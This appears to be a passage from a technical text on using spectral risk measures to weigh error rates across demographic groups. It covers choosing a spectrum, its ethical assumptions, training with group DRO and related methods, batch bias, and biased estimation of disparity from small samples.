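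Fröhlich and Williamson show that spectral measures divide into two basic kinds, depending on whether the spectrum's height at its worst-off end, w(1), is finite. If it is finite and losses are never negative, the measure cannot exceed w(1) times the average loss. Anyone who adopts the spectrum 2q, for which w(1) = 2, therefore accepts that inequality can never raise the measure above twice the average loss. If w(1) is infinite, as with the square-root and logarithmic spectra, no fixed multiple of the average loss limits the measure for all populations.

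### Finding the exchange rate

The last column of the table suggests a way to choose. The developer, or preferably the people affected, can say how many extra mistakes in the best-off group they would accept to prevent one in the worst-off group. The question has to be asked in numbers of people, because percentages are misleading when groups differ in size. Under the spectrum 2q, preventing 5 mistakes in Group 4 justifies at most 19.5 more in Group 1. In percentage points, the same trade lowers Group 4's error rate by one point and raises Group 1's by at most 0.39 points, which makes it seem as if Group 4 counts for less.

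Suppose the answer is three mistakes. In a mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.8, this fixes the shares at about 71% for the mean and 29% for CVaR. A developer who doesn't use a ready-made family needs an answer for each of the other groups too. If people would accept 1.5 mistakes in Group 1 to prevent one in Group 2, and 2 to prevent one in Group 3, the weights per person are in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 3. Dividing these by their population average of 1.4 gives 0.71, 1.07, 1.43 and 2.14. The result is a valid spectrum with four steps, as long as the answers never decrease from the best-off group to the worst-off. It gives 0.166 for Model A and 0.155 for Model B.

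These steps belong to positions on the line, and training may change which group occupies each one. If Group 1 became the worst off and Group 4 the best off, Group 1 would occupy the whole upper half of the line, with an average weight of 1.29. One mistake in the worst-off group would then count as much as only 1.8 mistakes in the best-off group. Anyone who finds that ratio too low has to revise the spectrum.

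To check the choice of spectrum, one can also ask how many extra mistakes would be acceptable in exchange for equal losses. When everyone has the same loss, every spectral measure equals that loss. Model A's value of 0.171 under the spectrum 2q therefore means that A is rated as bad as a model with a loss of 0.171 for everyone. In a population of 10,000, that equal model would make 290 more mistakes than A. Someone who thinks this is too many extra mistakes to accept for equality needs a flatter spectrum.

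A rough estimate of how much more the worse-off groups count is sometimes enough to choose between two models. Switching from Model A to Model B adds 180 mistakes in Groups 1 and 2 and prevents 135 in Groups 3 and 4. If everyone in Groups 1 and 2 has one weight and everyone in Groups 3 and 4 has another, B is better whenever people would accept more than 1.33 mistakes among the better-off to prevent one among the worse-off.

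### Parameters with misleading names

In finance, the numbers that control a spectrum are often called coefficients of risk aversion, but a higher coefficient doesn't always mean more aversion to risk. In *Spectral Risk Measures*, Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2011) studied exponential and power spectra modelled on the utility functions with the same names. They found that when γ is below 1 in a power spectrum, raising it moves weight from high losses to low ones. In the running example, Model A's value falls from 0.200 at γ = 0.5 to 0.149 at γ = 0.9. A developer who raised γ within this range to protect the worst-off group would give that group less weight.

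Dowd and colleagues say this behaviour calls for special care with power spectra. Dowd and Cotter (2011), in *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function*, likewise prefer the exponential family, which they find more intuitive. For fairness, though, the problem is more with how γ is labelled than with the shape of the curves. The square-root spectrum is a power spectrum, and it guarantees everyone a minimum weight while strongly protecting small groups. The developer only has to remember that a lower γ means more concern for the worst-off.

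Some of the other oddities that Dowd and colleagues report are mistakes. As γ falls to zero, t^γ approaches 1 for every positive share t, so the measure approaches the worst-group loss, not zero as they state. For Model A, it is 0.337 at γ = 0.1 and approaches 0.40 as γ falls further. Raising the parameter of an exponential spectrum, or of a power spectrum with γ above 1, can never lower the measure, although they state that it could for some distributions. Raising either parameter raises the distortion φ at every share t, and by Hardy's lemma, which Fröhlich and Williamson use, a higher distortion never gives a lower value. Dowd and colleagues also find it strange that the exponential measure approaches the mean as k falls to zero, but a fairness measure should do this, because someone with no aversion to inequality cares only about the average.

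With the exponential family, the problem is instead that a large k can leave a group with almost no weight, even though the measure itself rises smoothly with k. For losses that follow a standard normal distribution, *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) reports a smooth rise from about 1.08 at k = 5 to 1.95 at k = 25. But in the running example, k = 25 gives each member of Group 1 a weight of less than 0.00001. Preventing one mistake in Group 4 would then outweigh nearly two million mistakes in Group 1, which has only 5,000 members. So although the spectrum is positive everywhere, in practice it ignores half the population, as CVaR does.

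### The same weights in welfare economics

Economists who study income inequality have used rank-based weights for decades. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, examined measures that sort incomes and give lower incomes larger weights. Menahem Yaari proposed a formula of this kind for decisions under risk in 1987 and applied it to inequality a year later. Spectral measures of group losses reverse the direction, giving higher losses larger weights, because a high loss is bad and a high income is good. For incomes, the spectrum 2q corresponds to weighting each income by its rank counted from the top. Creedy and Subramanian, in *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements*, note that this weighting generates the ordinary Gini measure.

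This literature helps in choosing a spectrum because economists have worked out which value judgements the weights express. Aristondo, García-Lapres and colleagues (2012) compare the Gini, Bonferroni and De Vergottini indices and stress that the three respond differently to transfers between people. The slope of the corresponding spectrum explains the difference. Suppose a model moves some loss from one person to another who is a tenth of the line better off. Under the Gini spectrum, 2q, the benefit is the same wherever the two people are on the line. The Bonferroni index corresponds to the logarithmic spectrum, which is steepest at the worst-off end, so the transfer matters most when both people are badly off. The De Vergottini spectrum is steepest at the best-off end, so the transfer matters most when both are well off. Few people would choose the De Vergottini spectrum for error rates,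 because the concern is usually with the groups a system serves worst.

### What all spectral measures assume

Choosing any spectrum involves some ethical commitments. Fröhlich and Williamson restate a theorem of Shigeo Kusuoka that identifies them. Apart from a technical continuity condition and borderline cases such as the worst case itself, the spectral measures are exactly the risk measures that are law-invariant, coherent and comonotonically additive.

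Law invariance means that the groups' identities do not affect the score. Coherence combines four conditions. As discussed earlier, monotonicity protects against levelling down, and subadditivity protects against splitting the population to lower the score. The other two conditions preserve the exchange rate between groups. Translation invariance does so when every loss rises by the same amount, and homogeneity does so when every loss is multiplied by the same factor.

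Williamson and Menon call homogeneity "desirable but not essential". They want it because multiplying the loss function by a constant doesn't change the underlying problem, so it shouldn't change which model is best. But homogeneity also keeps the trade-off between groups the same when all losses shrink in proportion. Suppose two groups of equal size have losses of 0.1 and 0.3. Under the spectrum 2q, preventing one mistake in the worse-off group counts as much as preventing three in the other. The same would be true if the losses were 0.001 and 0.003. Someone could reasonably think that such a tiny disparity doesn't justify any extra mistakes, but they would have to give up homogeneity, for example by ignoring deviations below a threshold.

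Homogeneity and translation invariance don't settle whether inequality is about ratios or differences. If losses of 0.1 and 0.3 both double, their ratio stays the same but their difference doubles. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* shows that a weighted sum of ranked incomes is compatible with either view and with a range of views in between. With group losses, someone who cares about differences can use the deviation, and someone who cares about ratios can divide it by the mean.

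Two sets of losses are comonotone if they rank the groups in the same order. Comonotonic additivity requires the measure of their combined losses to equal the sum of the two separate measures. Suppose a public agency uses Model A to decide on one benefit and Model B to decide on another, for the same people, and both models do best on Group 1 and worst on Group 4. Under the spectrum 2q, the measure of the combined losses and the sum of the separate measures are both 0.328. The Dutch risk measure, which is coherent but not spectral, gives 0.3178 for the combined losses and 0.3184 for the sum.

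The financial reasoning is that two investments that always do badly together cannot offset each other, so the risk of holding both should be no lower than the sum of their separate risks. The same holds for a group that both systems serve badly. Some people would also argue that being worst off in every system is worse than the sum of the separate harms, because disadvantages compound. No coherent measure can represent this, since subadditivity means the combined value cannot exceed the sum. If the two systems ranked the groups differently, a spectral measure could put the combined value below the sum. This assumes that good treatment by one system makes up for bad treatment by the other, which is plausible for two similar benefits but less so for a loan and a medical diagnosis.

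### Which group is worse off

Williamson and Menon describe law invariance as "clearly a desirable attribute" for a fairness measure. It prevents a developer from favouring a preferred group and calling the result fair. But many people think that a group's history matters. Suppose a bank refused to lend to one of two equally large groups for decades, and it can now choose between two models. The first has a loss of 0.3 for the excluded group and 0.1 for the other, and the second has the reverse. Every spectral measure with population shares gives the two models the same value. On a corrective view of justice, which holds that wrongdoers owe something to the people they wronged, the first model is worse because it adds to a harm that the bank caused.

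Williamson and Menon partly address this problem in the same paper by letting the developer replace the population shares with other weights to favor a particular group. If the bank gives the excluded group a weight of 70% instead of its 50% population share, the spectrum 2q gives a risk of 0.282 for the model that treats this group worse and 0.202 for the model that treats the other group worse.

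A drawback is that this adjustment raises the excluded group's weight even when that group is better off. In the reversed case, its loss is a third of the other group's, but its members still have almost the same weight per person (0.98 against 1.02). With a larger adjustment, they would have more weight than the people who are worse off. The weights also don't determine what the bank owes. Someone who holds the corrective view may want compensation or an apology, which a lower error rate doesn't provide.

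### Trade-offs that depend on a third group

With a spectral measure, how much one group's loss counts relative to another's can depend on the loss of a third group. In an example with three equal-sized groups, the spectrum 2q gives weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 from best-off to worst-off. The first group has a loss of 0.10 and the second has a loss of 0.20.

| Loss of the third group | Mistakes accepted in the first group to prevent one in the second |
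|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.67 |
| 0.15 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 3 |

The first two groups are the same in every row, so prioritarians, who care only about the absolute level of each group's loss, see no reason for the rate to change. They would instead sum a function that gets steeper as a group's loss grows, such as the square of the loss. With squared losses, the rate between 0.10 and 0.20 is always 2, whatever the third group's loss is. Economists call this property separability.

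Defenders of rank-based weights can reply that fairness is comparative, so every group's position matters. For example, a group whose loss is 0.20 has a stronger complaint when most others have 0.05 than when most others have 0.30. But the table only partly fits this reply. The rate is highest when the third group is in the middle, because the other two groups are then furthest apart in rank. It is hard to see why that alone should triple the second group's claim.

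Separability has its own drawback. Squared losses are not translation invariant, so if every loss rises by 0.10, the rate between the same two groups falls from 2 to 1.5, although the gap hasn't changed. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that this conflict is general. If a rule is separable, treats people impartially, meets some basic conditions and gives the same ranking when all values are rescaled or shifted together, it must be essentially either the sum or a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off. Anyone who wants a compromise between these two has to give up separability, as spectral measures do, or let the ranking depend on the scale, as prioritarians do. Prioritarians therefore need a loss with a meaningful zero point, which an error rate has but many of the surrogate losses used in training do not.

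### Risk to oneself and inequality between people

The same formula describes a cautious person facing a gamble and a society that dislikes inequality. Fröhlich and Williamson treat the two problems as analogous, and their arguments for the spectral family come mostly from decisions under uncertainty. They point out that standard expected utility theory explains caution entirely by the shape of the utility function, but they think a person can also reasonably dislike spread in outcomes for its own sake. They cite the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defended rank-based weights for an individual's gambles in a 2013 book.

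Buchak later extended the argument to justice. She imagined people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which position in society they would have. Harsanyi's observer would maximise average utility, while Rawls's parties would make the worst position as good as possible. Buchak argued that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should choose cautiously, within reason. This leads to a rule between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, which gives more weight to the interests of people who are relatively worse off.

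Critics of such arguments reply that a gamble and a distribution differ in who bears the loss. A person who loses a gamble also had a chance to win, but under Model A, nobody in Group 4 benefits from Group 1's low error rate. These critics hold that a preference for less inequality must be justified by what people owe each other, and that evidence about how people gamble is irrelevant.

If the analogy holds, a developer could set the spectrum by estimating people's attitudes to risk. Otherwise, the developer has to ask directly about trade-offs between people. Even if the analogy holds, a published coefficient of risk aversion would be the wrong number to use, because such coefficients usually describe the curve of a utility function over money, whereas a spectrum is a curve over ranks. Dowd and colleagues transfer the coefficient from one to the other because the formulas look alike, and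 they concede that they have not shown the choice to be unique.

Keeping the two kinds of aversion separate also prevents double counting. If a large error does a person more than twice the harm of a small one, the loss function should reflect that. Once the loss measures the harm to each person correctly, the spectrum should set only how much more weight the worse-off groups get.

### When people disagree about the spectrum

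Fröhlich and Williamson think people will always disagree about fairness, so they expect disputes over the spectrum and asked whether mathematics could supply a compromise. They considered a broad class of rules that take two risk measures and produce one in between. They found that the distortion of the result depends only on the two original distortions and on a function that describes the rule. That function can be chosen almost as freely as a distortion, so two people who disagree about the spectrum can disagree just as widely about how to compromise.

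Suppose one person wants the spectrum 2q and another wants CVaR at 0.8. Four simple ways of combining their distortions give these weights:

| Rule | Weight of Group 4 | Weight of Groups 3 and 4 together |
|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two | 0.098 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean | 0.156 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.174 | 0.68 |
| Higher of the two | 0.25 | 1 |

All four rules give the same result if the two people are swapped. This symmetry doesn't guarantee a real compromise, because the lower of the two distortions is the first person's choice and the higher is the second person's.

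The two people can still reach agreement despite this result. Any rule in the class gives a distortion between the two originals, and if both people give the worst-off 5% the same weight, every compromise keeps that weight. They can also reason about what a good rule should do. Averaging the two distortions respects unanimity, because if both people's measures favour the same model, their average does too. The geometric mean can fail to respect unanimity. With three equal groups, take one model with losses of 0.1664, 0.2664 and 0.3664 and another with losses of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40. The ordinary average and the spectrum 2q both slightly favour the first model, but the geometric mean of their distortions favours the second.

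## Training a model on the new objective

Training is a search for the model parameters with the lowest spectral value, given the developer's choice of loss, groups and spectrum. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. The gradient of a group's loss lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes.

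### One training step

Each step has five parts:

1. Calculate each group's loss under the current parameters.
2. Sort the groups from the lowest loss to the highest.
3. Give each group its weight by integrating the spectrum over the group's slice of the line.
4. Multiply each group's gradient by its weight and add up the results.
5. Move the parameters a small distance against this sum, then start again.

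Training on average loss differs only in that the weights are always the population shares, so there is nothing to sort.

Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter, θ. Setting θ = 0 gives Model A, setting θ = 1 gives Model B, and each group's loss changes linearly between them. The table shows the first step from Model A with the spectrum w(q) = 2q.

| Group | Loss at θ = 0 | Slope of the loss | Weight in the average | Spectral weight |
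|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.14 | +0.01 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.2625 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.0975 |
| Weighted sum of slopes | | | +0.0045 | −0.0140 |

Raising θ moves the model towards Model B. It increases the average loss but reduces the spectral measure, so ordinary training lowers θ and spectral training raises it. With a step size of 10, spectral training raises θ to 0.14, Group 4's loss falls from 0.40 to about 0.375, and the spectral measure falls from 0.1711 to 0.1691.

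Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, show that standard software can differentiate a spectral risk measure in four lines of code, which compute the losses, sort them, take their weighted sum and differentiate it. The software treats the current order of the losses as fixed when it differentiates. *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) confirms that this shortcut gives a valid subgradient of the sample's spectral risk measure, and that the subgradient converges as the sample grows. In both papers, the sorted losses are those of individual examples. To apply the method to groups, the developer first averages the losses within each group, then sorts those averages.

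### Ties between groups

If the losses keep changing at the same rates beyond Model B, Group 4's loss overtakes those of Groups 3 and 2, then equals Group 1's at θ ≈ 1.43, where both are about 0.143. The slope of the spectral measure is −0.006 just before this point and +0.004 just after it, so the objective has its minimum there, at a kink shaped like a shallow V.

At the tie, Group 4's weight is 0.0525 if it is ranked as worse off than Group 1 and 0.0025 if it is ranked as better off. Every value in between is also valid, with Group 1 getting the rest of their combined weight, and each gives a subgradient. A weight of about 0.024 for Group 4 makes the slope zero, which confirms that the tie is the minimum. But software picks one order or the other, so with a fixed step size θ jumps back and forth across the kink. The simplest fix is to shrink the steps as training goes on.

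Mehta and colleagues point out that individual losses have zero probability of being exactly equal when they vary continuously, and that the objective is smooth around its minimum if all the losses there are different. Group losses are less likely to meet that condition because the objective pulls them together, and the best model may well have two or more groups with the same loss.

### Why the problem stays convex

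A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Convex training problems are easier to solve because any minimum that gradient descent finds is the lowest overall.

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, so is the spectral measure. Each group's loss is an average of convex losses, so it is convex too, and its value halfway between any two parameter settings is at most the average of its values at those settings. Because the measure is monotone, its value at the halfway point is no higher than the measure of those averaged losses. Because the measure is also convex in the group losses, the measure of the averaged losses is no higher than the average of the measure's values at the two settings. The same argument works for any other point between them.

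Williamson and Menon present the convexity of the new objective as an advantage over earlier fairness methods with non-convex objectives. The objective is convex for linear models trained with the squared hinge loss, for example. Convexity is not guaranteed if the spectrum decreases anywhere, or for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters even under ordinary training.

### Thresholds instead of sorting

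Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that one can calculate CVaR without sorting, by minimising over a threshold ρ:

CVaR_α = min over ρ of { ρ + 1/(1 − α) · Σ p_s · max(0, L_s − ρ) }

The sum is the average excess above the threshold ρ, and groups below ρ contribute nothing to it. Raising ρ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of people in groups above ρ, divided by 1 − α. The two effects balance when that share equals 1 − α, which makes ρ a quantile.

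For Model A at α = 0.8, the objective is 0.31 with a threshold ρ of 0.10 and 0.325 with a threshold of 0.30. Any threshold from 0.14 to 0.20 gives the minimum, 0.25, which is the CVaR calculated earlier. Training adjusts ρ and the model's parameters together, and the problem is still convex if the loss is convex.

A spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs and needs one threshold for each. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) gives the version with one threshold, which combines the mean with a single CVaR. The four-step spectrum from the previous section, with weights in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 3, needs three thresholds because it combines 71.4% mean with 17.9% CVaR at 0.5, 7.1% CVaR at 0.8 and 3.6% CVaR at 0.95.

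With a few groups, a smooth spectrum such as 2q needs only finitely many thresholds, even though it rises at every level. Only the levels where one group's slice can end and another's begin affect the result. The running example has 13 such levels, counting every possible order of the groups, so 13 thresholds reproduce the measure exactly. With n groups of equal size, n − 1 thresholds are enough.

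Acerbi and Simonetti (2002), in *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk*, extended the threshold method to general spectral measures. The resulting function is convex in all its arguments and needs no sorting, so standard optimisation software can handle it. Specialised methods can be faster. Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, split a related problem into smaller parts, and the computing effort grows only in proportion to the number of data points.

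### The worst case over population mixes

A spectral measure is also the highest average loss that can result from changing the groups' shares within certain limits:

R_w = max over q of Σ q_s · L_s

The new shares q_s must be non-negative and add up to 1, and no set of groups may receive more than φ evaluated at its combined population share. Giving the worst-off group as much as this limit allows, then the next worst off, and so on, produces the maximum. For Model A and the spectrum 2q, this gives the same spectral weights as the training step above.

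This formula links the method to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the least favourable population in a specified set. Model A's value of 0.171 means that its average loss would stay at or below 0.171 in any population whose mix of groups stayed within the limits, if each group's loss stayed the same. Fröhlich and Williamson use the term "hallucinated ambiguity" because a developer can know the groups' true shares and still train as if they were uncertain.

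For CVaR, no group's weight may exceed 1/(1 − α) times its share. If the only limit is that the weights add up to 1, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst-off group, and the method becomes group DRO, which minimises the worst-group loss. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) treats group DRO and the average of the k worst group losses as special cases of a "weighted ranking of group losses", which is a spectral measure in which every group occupies an equal slice of the line.

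### Group DRO as an algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a widely used training method for group DRO. Instead of sorting the groups at every step, it stores a weight for each group and adjusts it gradually. The computer draws an example from some group, raises that group's weight according to the loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and then moves the model's parameters against the example's gradient, multiplied by the group's weight. The weight update is:

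q_s ← q_s · exp(η · loss), then rescale

If the four groups start with equal weights and their losses stay as they are under Model A, ten updates to each weight with η = 1 change the weights to 0.04, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.79. An earlier method moved all the weight at once to the group with the highest loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version shifts the weights gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

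For a spectral measure, the computer must also bring the weights back within the limits set by φ after each update. Soma and colleagues note that, for equally weighted groups, a known algorithm does this in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of groups. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) do the same for the average of the k worst groups. They recommend using this average when one outlying group would otherwise dominate training.

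These two papers also reduced the number of samples that theory requires for a given accuracy. In the convex case, that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, rather than with its square as in Sagawa and colleagues' guarantee, so ten groups need about a tenth as many samples. Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in how Soma and colleagues' proof handles dependence between steps, but they proved the same rate for their own algorithm.

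Calculating the weights once and then training on a fixed weighted average can miss the best model. In the example with θ, fixing the weights from the first step would keep the slope at −0.014, so θ would rise past the best point while the losses of Groups 1 and 2 grew. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in convex problems the robust solution is a minimiser of some fixed weighted average, but finding the right weights requires solving the original problem. In non-convex problems there may be no such weights. In their counterexample with two data points, the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

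### Why small batches distort the weights

Calculating every group's loss at each step takes a lot of computation when the data set is large, so developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch. This estimate is right on average when the objective is average loss, but generally not when it is a spectral measure, because the measure's weights depend on the order of the group losses, and that order is often wrong in a small batch.

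Small batches pull training back towards the ordinary average because they can put the groups in the wrong order or leave them tied. For example, if two equal groups have error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the spectrum 2q should give the worse-off group a weight of 0.75. But when each batch has ten people from each group, the better-off group has more errors in 16% of batches, and the groups tie in another 21%. With the weight split evenly at ties, the worse-off group's average weight is only 0.61. With 100 people per group, it is about 0.74.

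Some groups may be missing from a batch altogether. A random batch of 20 people contains nobody from Group 4 about 36% of the time. In a batch of one, the only group present gets all the weight, so the developer is unknowingly training on average loss. Mehta and colleagues make this point for individual losses and give an upper limit on the bias. The limit falls as the batch becomes a larger part of the data set, and is proportional to the largest difference between the spectrum and 1. That difference is 1 for the spectrum 2q but 4 for CVaR at 0.8, so the bias can be larger for steep spectra.

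Sagawa and colleagues note that the threshold method has the same problem in another form. Suppose a group's loss is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.25, so the group should contribute nothing. In a batch with ten of its members, the measured error rate is above the threshold 32% of the time, and the group's gradient is then added to the sum. A CVaR of individual losses avoids this problem because each person's excess over the threshold is known exactly, but the group method is designed to average losses within groups, which makes training harder.

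### Remedies for batch bias

If the dataset has only a few thousand records, the developer can avoid the bias by using all of them at every step. For larger datasets, one remedy is stratified sampling, which draws a set number of people from every group. This ensures that no group is missing, but sorting the groups based on ten people from each is still unreliable.

Group DRO's gradually updated weights solve this second problem because they come from earlier steps and so don't depend on the errors in the current batch. Each update also uses the group losses themselves rather than their order, so an unbiased sample is enough. Zhang and colleagues combine the two remedies by drawing one example from every group at each step.

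Equal sampling goes through the records of small groups faster than those of large ones. If the data set has 5,000 people from Group 1 and 500 from Group 4, training goes through Group 4's records ten times for every pass through Group 1's. Zhang and colleagues offer versions for groups of unequal size, which either draw from smaller groups less often or use smaller batches for them.

Running estimates are another remedy. After each batch, the computer updates its record of a group's loss by mixing in a little of the new measurement:

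new estimate = (1 − β) · old estimate + β · batch loss

With β = 0.1, the estimate is about as precise as an average over 19 batches, as long as the model changes slowly. If the model changes quickly, the estimate lags behind. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) used running estimates to fine-tune language models that classify messages between patients and clinicians. Their groups were nine types of message rather than groups of people, and the rarest had 26 annotations. They also raised the weights of hard groups without lowering those of easy ones. After rescaling, this guarantees every group a minimum weight, much as mixing in the mean does in a spectral measure.

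Smoothing makes the weights less sensitive to errors in the losses. In the worst-case formula, the developer subtracts a penalty for moving the weights away from the population shares. If the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the squared changes, then for two equal groups under the spectrum 2q, a gap of 0.01 between their losses gives weights of 0.45 and 0.55. The worse-off group reaches its full weight of 0.75 only at a gap of 0.05. The smoothed objective has no kink where the two losses are equal, and its value is never more than about 0.006 below the original. However, very small gaps have less influence, so the smoothed objective is no longer homogeneous.

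Variance reduction shrinks the remaining noise in the gradients. Mehta and colleagues occasionally calculate all the losses and gradients, sort the losses and fix the weights. They then take many fast steps, each using one example. Each step takes the example's current gradient, subtracts its gradient at the last full calculation, and adds the stored full gradient. As the model settles, the example's two gradients become nearly equal, so their difference adds little noise.

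*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method, Prospect, which combines smoothing, variance reduction and a running table of losses. The table becomes accurate as the model settles, so the bias disappears too. For smooth convex losses with an added penalty on large parameters, Prospect converges quickly with any amount of smoothing above zero, and the developer tunes only the step size. Both methods treat each example as a unit, so a developer would have to adapt them by giving each person their group's per-person weight. *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (2025) offers an approach that needs no batch at each step and applies to a broader family of measures.

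### When every training loss reaches zero

None of these remedies helps when a large neural network fits its training data almost perfectly, leaving every group loss close to zero. An example that the model fits exactly has a zero gradient under the squared loss, so increasing its weight has no effect.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that the weights may not affect which perfect fit the model reaches. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means training on average loss. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with more parameters than training examples, such as one with three parameters, all starting at zero, and two examples. The example from Group 1 has features (1, 0, 1) and outcome 1, and the example from Group 4 has features (0, 1, 1) and outcome 2. Under the squared loss, every training step adds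 multiples of these two lists of features to the parameters. The only combination of the two lists that fits both examples is (0, 1, 1), so training that reaches zero loss must end there, whatever weights the two groups had during training.

Zhai and colleagues checked this with a linear model with 784 parameters, trained on six images of handwritten digits. Average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also prove an approximate version of the result for very wide neural networks, and *Contextures*, a 2025 work on representation learning, restates the result. The argument covers any method that only reweights training examples, including spectral measures. It assumes that training continues until the fit is perfect, and the proof for neural networks depends on idealised conditions, so reweighting may still have some effect in practice.

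Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO improved worst-group accuracy over average-loss training on one dataset but not on another. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs which they grouped by gender and hair colour, both methods reached at least 99.9% training accuracy in every group and 41.1% worst-group accuracy on new images. On a set of bird photographs, both methods fitted the training data perfectly, but worst-group accuracy on new images was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with average-loss training.

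They prevented a perfect fit by using much stronger regularisation than usual. One form penalises large parameters by adding a coefficient times the sum of their squares to the loss. They raised this coefficient from its usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for the birds. The network could then no longer fit all the training data, so the group weights again determined which groups it fitted well. On CelebA's training images, the worst group's accuracy was 40.4% with average-loss training and 93.4% with group DRO, and the advantage carried over to new images.

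The other form is early stopping, which ends training before the fit becomes perfect. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows theoretically that, under average loss, errors on new data can be small at a well-chosen stopping point and grow as training approaches a perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues found that early stopping worked on a language task where the stronger penalty did not. But Zhai and colleagues show that regularisation must noticeably reduce performance on the training data, or the final model will still be close to the one from average-loss training.

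Even with strong regularisation, accuracy for small groups can drop more than for large ones between training data and new data. In the bird dataset, the drop was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_s to each group's training loss, where n_s is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.089 to the loss of a group of 500 and 0.028 to the loss of a group of 5,000.

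The same adjustment could work for a spectral measure, where it would move small groups towards the worse-off end of the ranking before the computer assigns the weights. It changes only the order, so it has no effect once every gradient is zero. A large C can also overcompensate. In the bird experiment, C = 2 balanced the groups' accuracies, while C = 4 raised accuracy for small groups and lowered it for large ones.

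The developer has to choose the penalty strength, the stopping point and C using held-out data with group labels, because training losses near zero cannot show which settings are best. In a data set of 10,000 people, a held-out tenth would include about 50 people from Group 4. Each mistake changes that group's measured error rate by two percentage points, so which setting looks best can easily depend on one or two people.

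## Estimating and testing group disparity from limited data

Tests of a finished model use only a sample of each group, and chance errors in the group averages make the groups look further apart than they are. Suppose the test data contain ten equally weighted groups of 100 people, and the model's true error rate is 0.20 in every group. Every spectral measure should then equal 0.20, with a deviation of zero. But each measured error rate has a standard error of √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.04, so on average the lowest of the ten measured rates is about 0.14 and the highest is about 0.26.

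For the spectrum w(q) = 2q, the deviation is half the expected difference between two random draws, as the Gini identity showed. The measured rates of two different groups differ by 0.045 on average, and two draws come from different groups nine times in ten. The expected deviation is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.020, all of it noise. Steeper measures do worse:

| Measure | Average false deviation, 100 people per group | With 1,000 people per group |
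|---|---|---|
| Spectral measure, w(q) = 2q | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| CVaR at level 0.8 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.062 | 0.019 |

This pattern fits Fröhlich and Williamson's conjecture that the more sensitive a risk measure is to the tail, the harder it is to estimate from a sample. They add that nobody yet knows exactly how the difficulty depends on the distortion φ.

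The bias follows from convexity. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over noisy inputs is at least its value at the average input. Lum, Zhang and Bower (*De-biasing "bias" measurement*, 2022) used this argument to show that several common disparity metrics, including the largest gap from the mean and the mean absolute deviation, overestimate disparity on average. They warn that a developer may then try to correct a disparity that doesn't exist and make the model worse for every group.

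With a spectral measure, the bias comes entirely from putting groups in the wrong order, which also biases gradients in small batches. If the order is right, the measure is a fixed weighted sum, so chance errors cancel out on average. The bias is therefore largest when the groups are nearly equal. In a held-out sample of 1,000 people, Model A's expected deviation under the spectrum 2q is about 0.029, almost exactly its true value. The expected deviation for Model B, the fairer model, is about 0.013, roughly a fifth above its true value of 0.011.

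### Reducing the bias

Halving the false deviation requires four times as many people. In the example of ten groups, the developer would need about 1,650 people per group to reduce it to 0.005. A random sample would have to include about 33,000 people to get that many from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Sampling extra people from small groups reduces the total number needed, as long as the measure still uses the groups' real population shares, but some groups may not have 1,650 members.

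Sample splitting removes the upward bias without new data. The developer uses half the test data to rank the groups and set their weights, then applies these weights to the losses in the other half. If the groups' true losses are all equal, the expected result is exactly 0.20. If they differ, the result is too low on average, because the true order gives the highest weighted sum and the ranking from the first half is sometimes wrong. For Model B and the sample of 1,000 people, the expected deviation falls from 0.013 to about 0.006, which is further from the true 0.011 than before. The two estimates are most useful together, since one is too high on average and the other too low. Splitting causes the most difficulty for small groups such as Group 4, which has 50 people in this sample and so only 25 in each half.

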